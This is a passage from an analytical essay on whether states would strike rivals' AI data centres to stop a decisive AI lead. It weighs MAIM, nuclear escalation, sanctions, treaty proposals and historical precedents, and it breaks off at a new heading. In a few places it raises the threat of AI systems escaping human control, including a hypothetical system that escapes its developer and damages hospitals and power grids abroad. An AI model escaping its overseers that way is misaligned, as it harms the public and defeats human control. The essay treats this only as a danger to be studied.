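L is just as uncertain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which domination by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe such as nuclear war, but concedes that this is "likely not realistic". If domination were only half as bad as the war, and the strike still worked half the time, p would have to exceed 26%. Some leaders would instead say that losing their country's independence is worse than losing any number of years' income. But they would probably say the same of nuclear war, and when both losses are enormous, sanctions hardly affect the decision.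 The rule is then roughly to strike if domination is more likely than war.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) breaks the fear of domination by the United States into three claims that an adversary might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would want to use one to destroy its rivals. If an adversary gives each claim a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, p is 12.5%, nearly twice the original break-even point. At 40% each, p is 6.4%, just below that point. No intelligence service could reliably tell 40% from 50% on questions like these.

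Experts disagree sharply even about the first doubt. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Patell and Guest would rather address the third doubt by having the United States show in advance that it would not use such power to threaten other countries' survival, which might keep p below the point where an adversary attacks. They admit that this would be hard, since leaders change, and a country that would suffer badly for breaking a promise today might suffer very little for it after becoming overwhelmingly strong.

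### The claim that powerful states pay little

Other scholars have argued that the costs themselves are usually small for a country as strong as the United States. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, political scientists at Dartmouth College, made this case in *World Out of Balance* (2008). States normally respond to a threatening power by arming and allying against it, but Brooks and Wohlforth thought the United States was too far ahead for anyone to try. They also doubted that breaking the rules on force damages a country's reputation on every other issue. Governments judge one another issue by issue, they argued, so a war without UN approval need not damage a country's trade agreements. In a 2005 article, they examined cases in which other powers seemed to be quietly obstructing the United States, including the opposition to the Iraq war, and concluded that commercial interests, regional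 worries and domestic politics explained these cases better than any wish to contain American power.

If that is right, the costs should also fade, because opposition that comes from domestic politics can disappear when the politics change. What happened after the invasion of Iraq mostly fits this view, since no state imposed sanctions on the United States and foreign opinion recovered when a new president took office.

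This view fits other countries less well than the United States, as Russia found in 2022. Brooks and Wohlforth also weren't writing about an attack on a peer. China's economy was about a third the size of America's in 2008 and is now more than 60% of it, and a strike on Chinese data centres would hit the country best able to retaliate. Even if they are right about countries other than the target, the calculation changes little. If sanctions, lost bases and protests cost nothing, E(C) in the invented example falls from 13.2 to 10, all of it from the chance of war, and the break-even probability falls from 6.6% to 5%.

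### Small costs or outweighed costs

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a frightened government would accept the costs of a strike, however large. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. MAIM does not depend on the costs being small, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not say that they are, so their argument gives no reason to expect light sanctions or loyal allies.

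Hendrycks and Khoja do predict in one passage that diplomatic opposition to sabotaging AI projects will weaken. The RAND critics had called threats of such sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance is the real aggression, and that opinion will come to reflect this. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect that, once security experts grasp what superintelligence means, states will find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's project. This may happen, but the nuclear comparison is weak support for it, because people came to accept a threat that nobody carried out. Governments might likewise get used to threats against data centres and still react with fury to an actual attack.

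History gives only mixed support to the idea that a great power would always act to stop a rival from becoming dominant. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let Soviet missiles stay in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, far above the 5% in the invented example, even though the missiles would not have given the Soviet Union anything like dominance. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that many of his advisers at first wanted. The United States also let both of its main rivals build the bomb. It did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and in September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President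 Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on Chinese nuclear sites.

Those leaders at least understood what a nuclear bomb could do. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They think a government might take the risk if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. On this account, p stays close to zero for years and then jumps, perhaps within weeks, and the government would have to decide whether to go to war based on an estimate it had only just formed.

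### A state only a few months behind

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of MAIM's critics, objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so they doubted that either could get a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a small gap into a huge one soon after it began. Later in the same essay, they answered David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. They said most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to intervene.

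These two replies are hard to combine. If a recursion takes two years, a rival three months behind can start its own long before the leader finishes. The rival could then compete, though it might remain dangerously far behind because the leader would be improving fast. If a recursion takes two weeks, the rival cannot catch up, but it also has almost no time to confirm what is happening and strike. It would have to guess that a recursion was coming and attack before it started. The case for a strike is strongest between these extremes, when a recursion is too fast to match but slow enough to interrupt. Nobody knows whether a real recursion would fall in that range.

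A state that is close behind can also spend more on its own AI or steal the leader's model, choices that the inequality leaves out. A strike has to be better than both of these, as well as better than doing nothing. A state far behind has fewer alternatives, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja use Russia, not China, as their example of a country that might choose war.

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and doubts that there will be a moment when anyone is about to dominate. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. He notes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model. If so, Beijing's p was low when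 he wrote in early 2026. He accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, thought the early stages of a self-reinforcing loop were arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do at AI companies.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In that case the leader would attack the follower, whereas the MAIM argument centres on a frightened follower attacking the leader. A leader would be defending its advantage rather than its survival, so its L would be smaller, and it would attack only if it expected the costs of war to be low.

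## The view that the costs would be prohibitive

China has several hundred nuclear warheads, and missiles that can reach any American city. Many analysts think this alone makes bombing its data centres too dangerous. They argue that sanctions, lost bases and angry allies would matter little beside the nuclear retaliation that could follow. If they are right, a government should not strike even when it has good reason to fear a rival's AI, and the threats that MAIM relies on would be hard to believe.

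### How sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and checked whether AI projects share them. They drew partly on *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), in which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether threats of sabotage could keep the peace.

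| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which to act |
| Visibility | Sensors detect incoming missiles | Developers could hide or disperse projects, and outsiders struggle to judge a system's abilities |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive to hit back | Nobody knows whether a state could still respond after an AI-enabled attack |
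| Success | Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move |
| Control | Weapons do not launch themselves | Systems may escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think in these terms |

Wildeford and Delaney judged that AI projects lack a clear red line, visibility, attribution and a shared understanding, and marked the other three features as doubtful.

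Timing is the difference that matters most for cost. A government that has suffered a nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but one that wants to stop a rival's AI has to attack first, while its own cities and the rival's nuclear forces are intact, so the rival can deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The review's wording was "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which included attacks on infrastructure, and it did not specify exactly which attacks would qualify. A Chinese leader might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and an American president would face the same choice over China.

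The lack of a red line makes retaliation more likely, because the target would not accept that it had done anything to deserve the attack. Governments treat training an AI model as normal business, and MAIM would work only if they came to regard a large training run or a new data centre as an act of war. In a comment on the article, a defender of MAIM answered that states could announce red lines in advance, such as using thousands of AIs to do fully automated AI research. The commenter expected this research to take months and to be visible from outside. But it may be hard to tell when a company has crossed that line, since companies already use AI agents for much of their engineering and could reach full automation gradually.

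A government that can't see its rival's AI work clearly also risks bombing the wrong site. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its best system at a particular site, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government fires missiles at the site to uphold deterrence, and risks nuclear escalation for no benefit.

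Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that milder forms of sabotage will stay available. Developers may soon have large numbers of AIs finding and fixing security flaws, and will guard their buildings more closely as the stakes rise. Even in recent wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. If hacking and infiltration stop working, a state that wants to enforce MAIM will have only missiles left, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

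AI could also make nuclear states more fearful of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better intelligence analysis could help states find submarines and missile launchers, which would push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. A government that feared such a strike might see bombers heading for its data centres and conclude that its nuclear forces were next.

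### What Americans and Chinese have said about a strike

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, made this argument about the strikes on Chinese data centres discussed in Jacob Stokes's CNAS report. He warned that they could start a war between two nuclear powers, 愛傳媒 reported. He also objected that the United States would be attacking over what the sites might be used for later. Stokes accepts that strikes could start such a war, but he and Hartung disagree about whether the option deserves study.

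The fiercest Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin, a commentator with a large online following who edited the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* until 2021. In a post on 4 September he wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation, first against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. If American forces hit data centres on the Chinese mainland, he argued, China must also hit targets in the United States, which it could do by putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile for a few hundred million yuan (roughly $50 million).

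Hu did not discuss the plan's most dangerous feature, which is that American radar could not tell whether the missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The president would have about half an hour to decide how to respond. In the 2000s, Congress refused to pay for conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles, partly because Russia might have mistaken a launch for a nuclear attack.

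Hu's post is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. He holds no official position, and he had reason to sound as fierce as possible because he was writing to deter the United States. He noted that officials in both countries avoid discussing an extreme showdown in public. Other Chinese reactions also came from commentators. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, told the Chinese outlet Kankan News that the talk of strikes showed American anxiety. 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, wrote that technological competition is no reason for war and described this as consistent with China's stance, but the wording was the site's own.

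China's published military doctrine is a better guide to how it would respond, though a general one. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government repeated that it would not attack unless attacked but would "surely counterattack" if it was. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If it kept to this doctrine, it would answer a conventional strike with conventional weapons. Many American officials doubt the no-first-use promise, and some Chinese strategists have suggested that it would no longer hold if an enemy used conventional weapons against China's nuclear forces or their command systems. An attacker could not rule out that a data centre used by the Chinese military was connected to those systems.

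Threats can do harm before anyone carries them out. Hu also used the CNAS report to argue that China should build up its nuclear arsenal faster, to more than the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030.

### What a war between the United States and China would cost

The best-known estimate comes from RAND's *War with China* (2016), by David Gompert, Astrid Cevallos and Cristina Garafola. *War with China* covers a war between the United States and China fought at sea, in the air and in cyberspace, mainly in the western Pacific. It assumes that neither side uses nuclear weapons, that trade between the two countries falls by 90%, and that much of China's other trade stops because it passes through the war zone. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics published estimates for a war over Taiwan and for a Chinese blockade of the island without a war. It put the worldwide cost of the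 war at about $10 trillion, including the effects of lost Taiwanese chips, broken trade links and a financial shock.

| Estimate | Scenario | Fall in US GDP | Fall in Chinese GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2016 | Severe war lasting a year | 5–10% | 25–35% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War over Taiwan, first year | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade of Taiwan, first year | 3.3% | 8.9% |

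GDP figures do not count deaths or destroyed equipment. In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most of them the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops.

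A war that began with American bombs on Chinese data centres would differ from all of these. Bloomberg's figure for China depends on American allies cutting their trade with it, which they would be much less willing to do if the United States had attacked first. China might therefore lose less than in a war over Taiwan. The United States might lose more, because the RAND researchers left out the kind of attack Hu proposes. They assumed that China would attack the American mainland only through cyberspace, since it had few conventional weapons that could reach it.

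These estimates count against the view that war would dwarf every diplomatic cost. A conventional war might cost the United States 5 to 10% of a year's income, and by late 2023 Russia's economy was already more than 5% below forecasts. In the first section's invented example, most of the expected cost of 13.2% of a year's income came from a 5% chance of a war costing 200%. If the war cost 10% instead, the top of RAND's range, the expected cost would fall to 3.7%, and the largest share would come from the middle outcome, with its broad sanctions and lost bases.

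Even a small chance of a large nuclear war would greatly raise the expected cost. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at about $13 million when it evaluates safety measures. At that rate, 100 million American deaths would cost $1,300 trillion, or about 40 years of American GDP. The two milder outcomes in the example add 3.2 points to the expected cost, and a nuclear war on that scale would add as much if its probability were only 1 in 1,250. If each life were valued at half as much, the probability would have to be 1 in 625. For a nuclear attack that killed one million people, it would have to be about 8% at the full $13 million per life.

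So a one-in-a-thousand chance that a strike would lead to nuclear war is enough to make the case for prohibitive costs, and no adviser could honestly promise a president that the chance was lower. The figure of 200 in the original example was also not excessive. If one conventional war in twenty turned into a nuclear war with 100 million American deaths, the average war would cost about 210.

### Would a strike lead to war?

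Nuclear powers have attacked each other's territory without a nuclear war. In May 2025 India struck sites in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan hit back, India struck Pakistani air bases, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire after four days. This is equally good evidence that such fighting can stay limited and that the target retaliates. However, India's first strikes were on what it called militant camps, which mattered far less to Pakistan than the AI industry does to China.

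In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had only a small nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet Union never carried out a preventive strike. Historians still argue over whether it seriously meant to or was trying to frighten China into border talks, which began that October.

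Retaliating would also be risky for China. The American nuclear stockpile is several times larger than China's, so threats like Hu's are hard to believe for the same reason that threats of sabotage are. Beijing might choose something smaller, such as a missile attack on one base or an embargo on rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons. Chinese limits on rare-earth exports briefly shut a Ford plant in Chicago in 2025. But Chinese leaders would be choosing their response after an attack on their own soil, with their public watching, and the United States might answer even a small reprisal with more bombing.

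Prohibitive costs also do not guarantee restraint, because leaders rarely choose a ruinous war outright. They choose a step that carries some risk of one. Kennedy's choice over Cuba, which Rendall and colleagues cite, was such a step. But his blockade gave Khrushchev time to think and a way to back down, since Soviet ships could turn round before they reached it. A state whose data centre had been bombed would have no similar way out, because giving in would not undo the damage. A public ultimatum would be closer to what Kennedy did.

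Rendall and colleagues expect more misjudgment than in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they cannot reliably measure AI capability, so both sides might go to war thinking they would win. One of them might not know that the other had already broken into its systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence by sabotage, despite the dangers they list. They think an unrestrained race to AGI would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they could not determine whether sabotage or a race would raise it more. If a race might end in war anyway, a strike adds less expected harm than it would if peace were otherwise assured. The added harm would still be substantial, because a race might well end without war, while bombing would start the fighting at once.

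### Alternatives to a strike

Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, has since co-written an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. They model this on the Cold War, when strategic developments stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines are the usual example, because they made a first strike pointless.

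In the previous section's inequality, Rideout would reduce L, the loss a state would suffer if its rival got ahead, and so reduce that state's reason to attack. It would also make an attack on the United States less useful. But if developers made their systems safe from hackers long before they could protect them from missiles, a frightened rival could attack only with missiles, which is the situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. The commenter who defended MAIM wanted states to do the opposite and deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable even when it becomes possible to protect them.

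Wildeford and Delaney mention a harsher option, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and hide their progress. They call this risky but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep open the chance of a decisive American victory. But secrecy would probably make rivals more afraid, so the option would increase both the harm an attacker could expect and the temptation to attack.

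Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international agreements on AI safety, which governments could back with inspections and severe economic sanctions. When the CNAS report came out, the two governments were preparing for their first formal bilateral talks on AI safety, planned for mid-September 2026, according to 愛傳媒.

Patell and Guest describe two ways for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other countries. One is to make breaking a promise more damaging to the United States, for instance by making the promise publicly. The other is to make such use of AI difficult or impossible. Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and changing the rules on who may use the systems and who may take the country to war. They answer the charge that these assurances reward adversaries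 by noting that a preventive war with a peer would probably be extremely costly for the United States even if it won.

Public promises are the weakest of these tools, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the United States gained from it. These tools would probably not reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would dominate it. But Patell and Guest point out that an adversary might expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would only have to last until then.

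## The view that the costs depend on whether other countries share the fear

On this view, the same strike on a data centre could have small or large international costs, depending on whether third countries believe the danger is real and whether the target has broken a rule they accept. Those countries might punish the strike as aggression or tolerate it as law enforcement.

The wars in Kosovo and Iraq give this view some support. In March 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. It did so without Security Council approval, which Russia would have vetoed. Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing and lost by 12 votes to 3. The political scientist Jonathan Chu points out in *Social Cues* (2025) that much of the international community judged the war illegal but legitimate. France, Germany and Turkey all took part. Four years later the United States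 invaded Iraq, again without approval, and all three stayed out. European governments remembered the massacre at Srebrenica and believed the danger in Kosovo was real, but many doubted the danger from Iraq. Kosovo was also a smaller war, fought from the air, so views of the danger probably don't explain the whole difference.

### Proposals to turn a strike into enforcement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for using force to enforce a ban in a March 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and cap the compute anyone may use for training, with no exceptions for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies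 should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put similar ideas into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Members would also allow no more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in any building that inspectors did not monitor.

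Article XII of the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state was developing superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The target could be a state that had never joined or one that had left after giving the required 12 months' notice. Force would be a last resort, and except in emergencies members would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not take territory or seek regime change.

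The members would also promise not to answer a measured strike with reprisals or sanctions. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would review each strike and could call for sanctions against a member that had attacked without need or used too much force. If governments kept these promises, an attacker would avoid most of the penalties that Russia has faced since 2014, at least from other members.

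### Objections to the proposals

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not agreed to it, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties. In a discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter said they knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a non-member except in response to an attack. Yudkowsky had cited Israel's bombing of Osirak as a precedent, and the commenter replied that the raid was unlawful and not based on any treaty. The MIRI draft instead relies on the right of self-defence under Article 51, which only a minority of lawyers would extend to strikes of this kind.

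A Security Council resolution would solve the legal problem. The United States and China would already agree, so only Britain, France or Russia could veto it. Strikes on states that had consented to them in advance would also be easier to defend, and there is precedent for such consent. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, although it has never used that power.

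The draft also leaves the attacker to judge the evidence, since any member could strike first and face the Executive Council later. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Inspectors would therefore have the most trouble settling a dispute between these two countries, whose war would do the most damage.

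Other critics think the plan would start the war it is meant to avoid. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected in 2023 that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than a likely nuclear war. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, made the same complaint and doubted that the superpowers would trust one another to keep their commitments.

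Yudkowsky answered such critics in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He compares enforcement to policing, where people can learn the rules and avoid the violence. If North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats warn it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons. He does not expect North Korea to retaliate with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the exchange, and he would not let the threat of retaliation stop the strike. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when leaders misread polite ones, as Hitler may have misread Britain's over Poland in 1939.

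North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council unanimously imposed sanctions. Most governments disliked the programme, but none bombed it, largely because North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul within minutes. Agreement among other countries does not stop the target from retaliating. In the first section's invented example, a treaty that reduced the response from broad sanctions and lost bases to light protests would lower the expected cost only from 13.2% of a year's income to about 11%, because nearly all of the remaining cost comes from war.

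A treaty could do more by changing the target. If the United States and China both stopped, the likely target would be a smaller state that had refused to join, and the two would have much less reason to fight each other. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to sign. If most governments became that worried, they could also cut off a defiant state's chips and trade, which might make bombing unnecessary.

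### What approval is worth in survey experiments

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of authorisation directly by describing a hypothetical war to survey respondents and randomly varying which international bodies approve of it. Most of these experiments ask Americans about American wars, so they measure domestic support rather than international costs.

In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. An institution's endorsement raised support among people who valued that institution and among people who lacked confidence in the president. Experiments by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz also found that institutions can shift opinion. In a draft of his book, Chu (2023) groups these experiments with studies that cast doubt on the usual explanation for such shifts, that approval persuades people of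 a war's merits.

Chu's own work is more useful here because part of it covers foreign opinion. In 2015 he commissioned two online surveys in Japan about an American intervention to stop a humanitarian crisis in a civil war. He also studied opinion in the United States, Egypt and the British Parliament.

| Who answered | What Chu compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans (527) | NATO approves, or opposes | Support about 26 points higher with approval |
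| Japanese (7,852) | Only the Security Council approves, or neither body does | About 7 points higher |
| Japanese (same surveys) | Only NATO approves, or neither body does | About 16 points higher |
| Egyptians | Approval from the Security Council, NATO or the Arab League | Only the Arab League had a significant effect |
| British MPs (103) | Which approval they would rather have, if only one | Substantially more chose NATO |

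In Japan, adding the Security Council's approval to NATO's made no significant difference. Chu concludes that people look to the group of countries they identify with, and that Japanese respondents identify with other democracies. If he is right, NATO's backing could win an attacker support in much of the rich democratic world without the UN's approval, but it would win little in Egypt, and probably little in India or Brazil.

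These figures probably overstate what approval would do for a strike on AI facilities. In the comparison group both bodies had opposed the war, so the 7 points are the difference between Security Council support and opposition, not the gain over never asking for approval. Chu's respondents were also judging a war to rescue civilians, which is easier to support than bombing an AI facility. And a shift in public opinion does not necessarily change what a government does. French opinion turned sharply against the United States over Iraq, but France imposed no sanctions.

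Seeking the Security Council's approval may help. Another experiment in Japan, by Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda, found that doing so raised support for American military action even when a permanent member blocked approval. But taking the case against a rival's data centre to the Security Council would give the rival time to hide the chips or copy the model elsewhere.

### Two different fears

A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would endanger Brazil as much as the country that built it. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they write that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member of the coalition. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes states trying to block a different danger, a rival's "AI-enabled strategic monopoly". A Chinese monopoly would frighten the United States far more than Brazil, and many governments would be just as unhappy with an American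 one. In a 2025 Pew survey, 42% of Americans named China as the greatest threat to their country, while 59% of Canadians and 68% of Mexicans named the United States.

The two fears also lead to different policies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised an American president. In the scenario, China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. If real officials divide in the same way, those who fear AI itself will have the argument most likely to persuade third countries,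 but they will also be the least inclined to bomb China.

If a government destroyed a rival's training run, saying the technology was too dangerous for anyone, but kept training its own AI, few people in other countries would believe it. MIRI's proposal addresses this by requiring the United States and China to stop as well. MAIM has no such requirement, although its supporters expect opinion to shift in favor of sabotage.

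In polls, people abroad show little sign of being ready to see AI as an emergency. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Concern reached 50% in the United States and Italy but only 16% in South Korea. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. An attacker would therefore probably find the least sympathy for its fears in the countries that also abstained in UN votes on Ukraine.

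Neither survey included questions about extinction or loss of control. In an American poll that October, 64% said that developers should wait to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or never build it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned the poll. Wanting developers to wait is also a much weaker position than wanting to bomb those who don't.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. MIRI's Executive Council would start with the United States and China, the two least trusted, so its verdict that a strike was justified might carry little weight with the public elsewhere.

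### Iraq's missing weapons and the warnings before Ukraine

Even a government that sincerely fears a rival's AI has to convince other countries of the danger, and the United States lost a good deal of trust in 2003 over its claims about Iraq. On 5 February, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories and was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The claim about the laboratories came mostly from a defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making it up. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2005 a commission appointed by President Bush concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's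 weapons.

In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed over 1,000 people, and the American and British governments correctly blamed the Syrian government. David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked Parliament to support military action in principle, and admitted that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He lost by 285 votes to 272. Chu reports that French opinion then hardened against strikes too, and that President Obama, who also lacked support in Congress, settled for a deal with Russia to remove the weapons. Part of the reason was that many voters were tired of war, but the false claim about Iraq's weapons ten years earlier also made it harder for leaders to win support for strikes on Syria.

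For about three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials published estimates of Russian troop numbers and described Moscow's plans, including one to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. On 17 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged earlier intelligence failures to the Security Council and said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". The French and German intelligence services still doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. Russia invaded a week later, and the G7 agreed on heavy sanctions within days.

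Blinken had advantages that a state would lack if it warned about a rival's AI. Private satellite companies were photographing the same tanks, he was not asking anyone to go to war, and it would be clear within weeks whether he was right. A successful preventive strike prevents the event that would have proved the attacker right. Historians still disagree about whether Iraq would have built a bomb at Osirak, and some think the raid drove it to start a larger secret programme. After an attack on a data centre, the target could claim for decades that it had been training something harmless, such as a translation model.

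### Why an AI threat is harder to prove than an enrichment plant

Inspectors can measure how close uranium is to being usable in a weapon. Power stations usually need uranium that is about 3 to 5% uranium-235, and bombs need roughly 90%. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface inside a plant and measure the particles, and at Iran's Fordow site in early 2023 they found some enriched to 83.7%. They can also estimate how much material a bomb requires and how long a plant would take to produce it. Governments that accepted these measurements still disagreed about whether Iran meant to build a weapon.

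With AI, countries would also disagree about whether the system being built was dangerous. Inspectors can estimate how much compute a training run uses, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous system. That amount would fall over time as algorithms improved. They estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, so after three years a developer could match today's model with about one twenty-seventh of the compute. A single new design can lower the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

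It is also hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. Its power use, heat and network traffic give some clues. Training also needs faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, but a finished model might be answering customers or helping to design its successor. Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity. His solution relies on inspectors inside the buildings, and a rival that had refused to sign would not let them in. Barnett and Scher warn that even a peace based on threats of sabotage would last only while states could see into one another's projects. They think states probably can for now, because the biggest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, but this could change.

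The RAND players struggled to judge whether an American company that wanted the government's help had really reached AGI. This would be hard even for officials who could question the company's engineers, and convincing the Indonesian government of the same thing about a Chinese company those officials could not visit would be much harder.

Evidence good enough to convince a sceptic might be too dangerous to share. A government that had stolen a rival's model could let other countries test it, but doing so would reveal how it had obtained the model and risk spreading the system it wanted to stop. Powell's slides were wrong, but showing them did not risk spreading weapons.

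Third countries would be much more likely to believe that a rival's AI is dangerous after an accident that harmed several of them, such as an AI system escaping its developer's computers and damaging hospitals or power grids abroad. They would then have their own evidence, and might tolerate or even join a strike on the developer. By then, though, copies of the system might already be running in other countries.

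## Who attacks and who is attacked: the strikes on Iran

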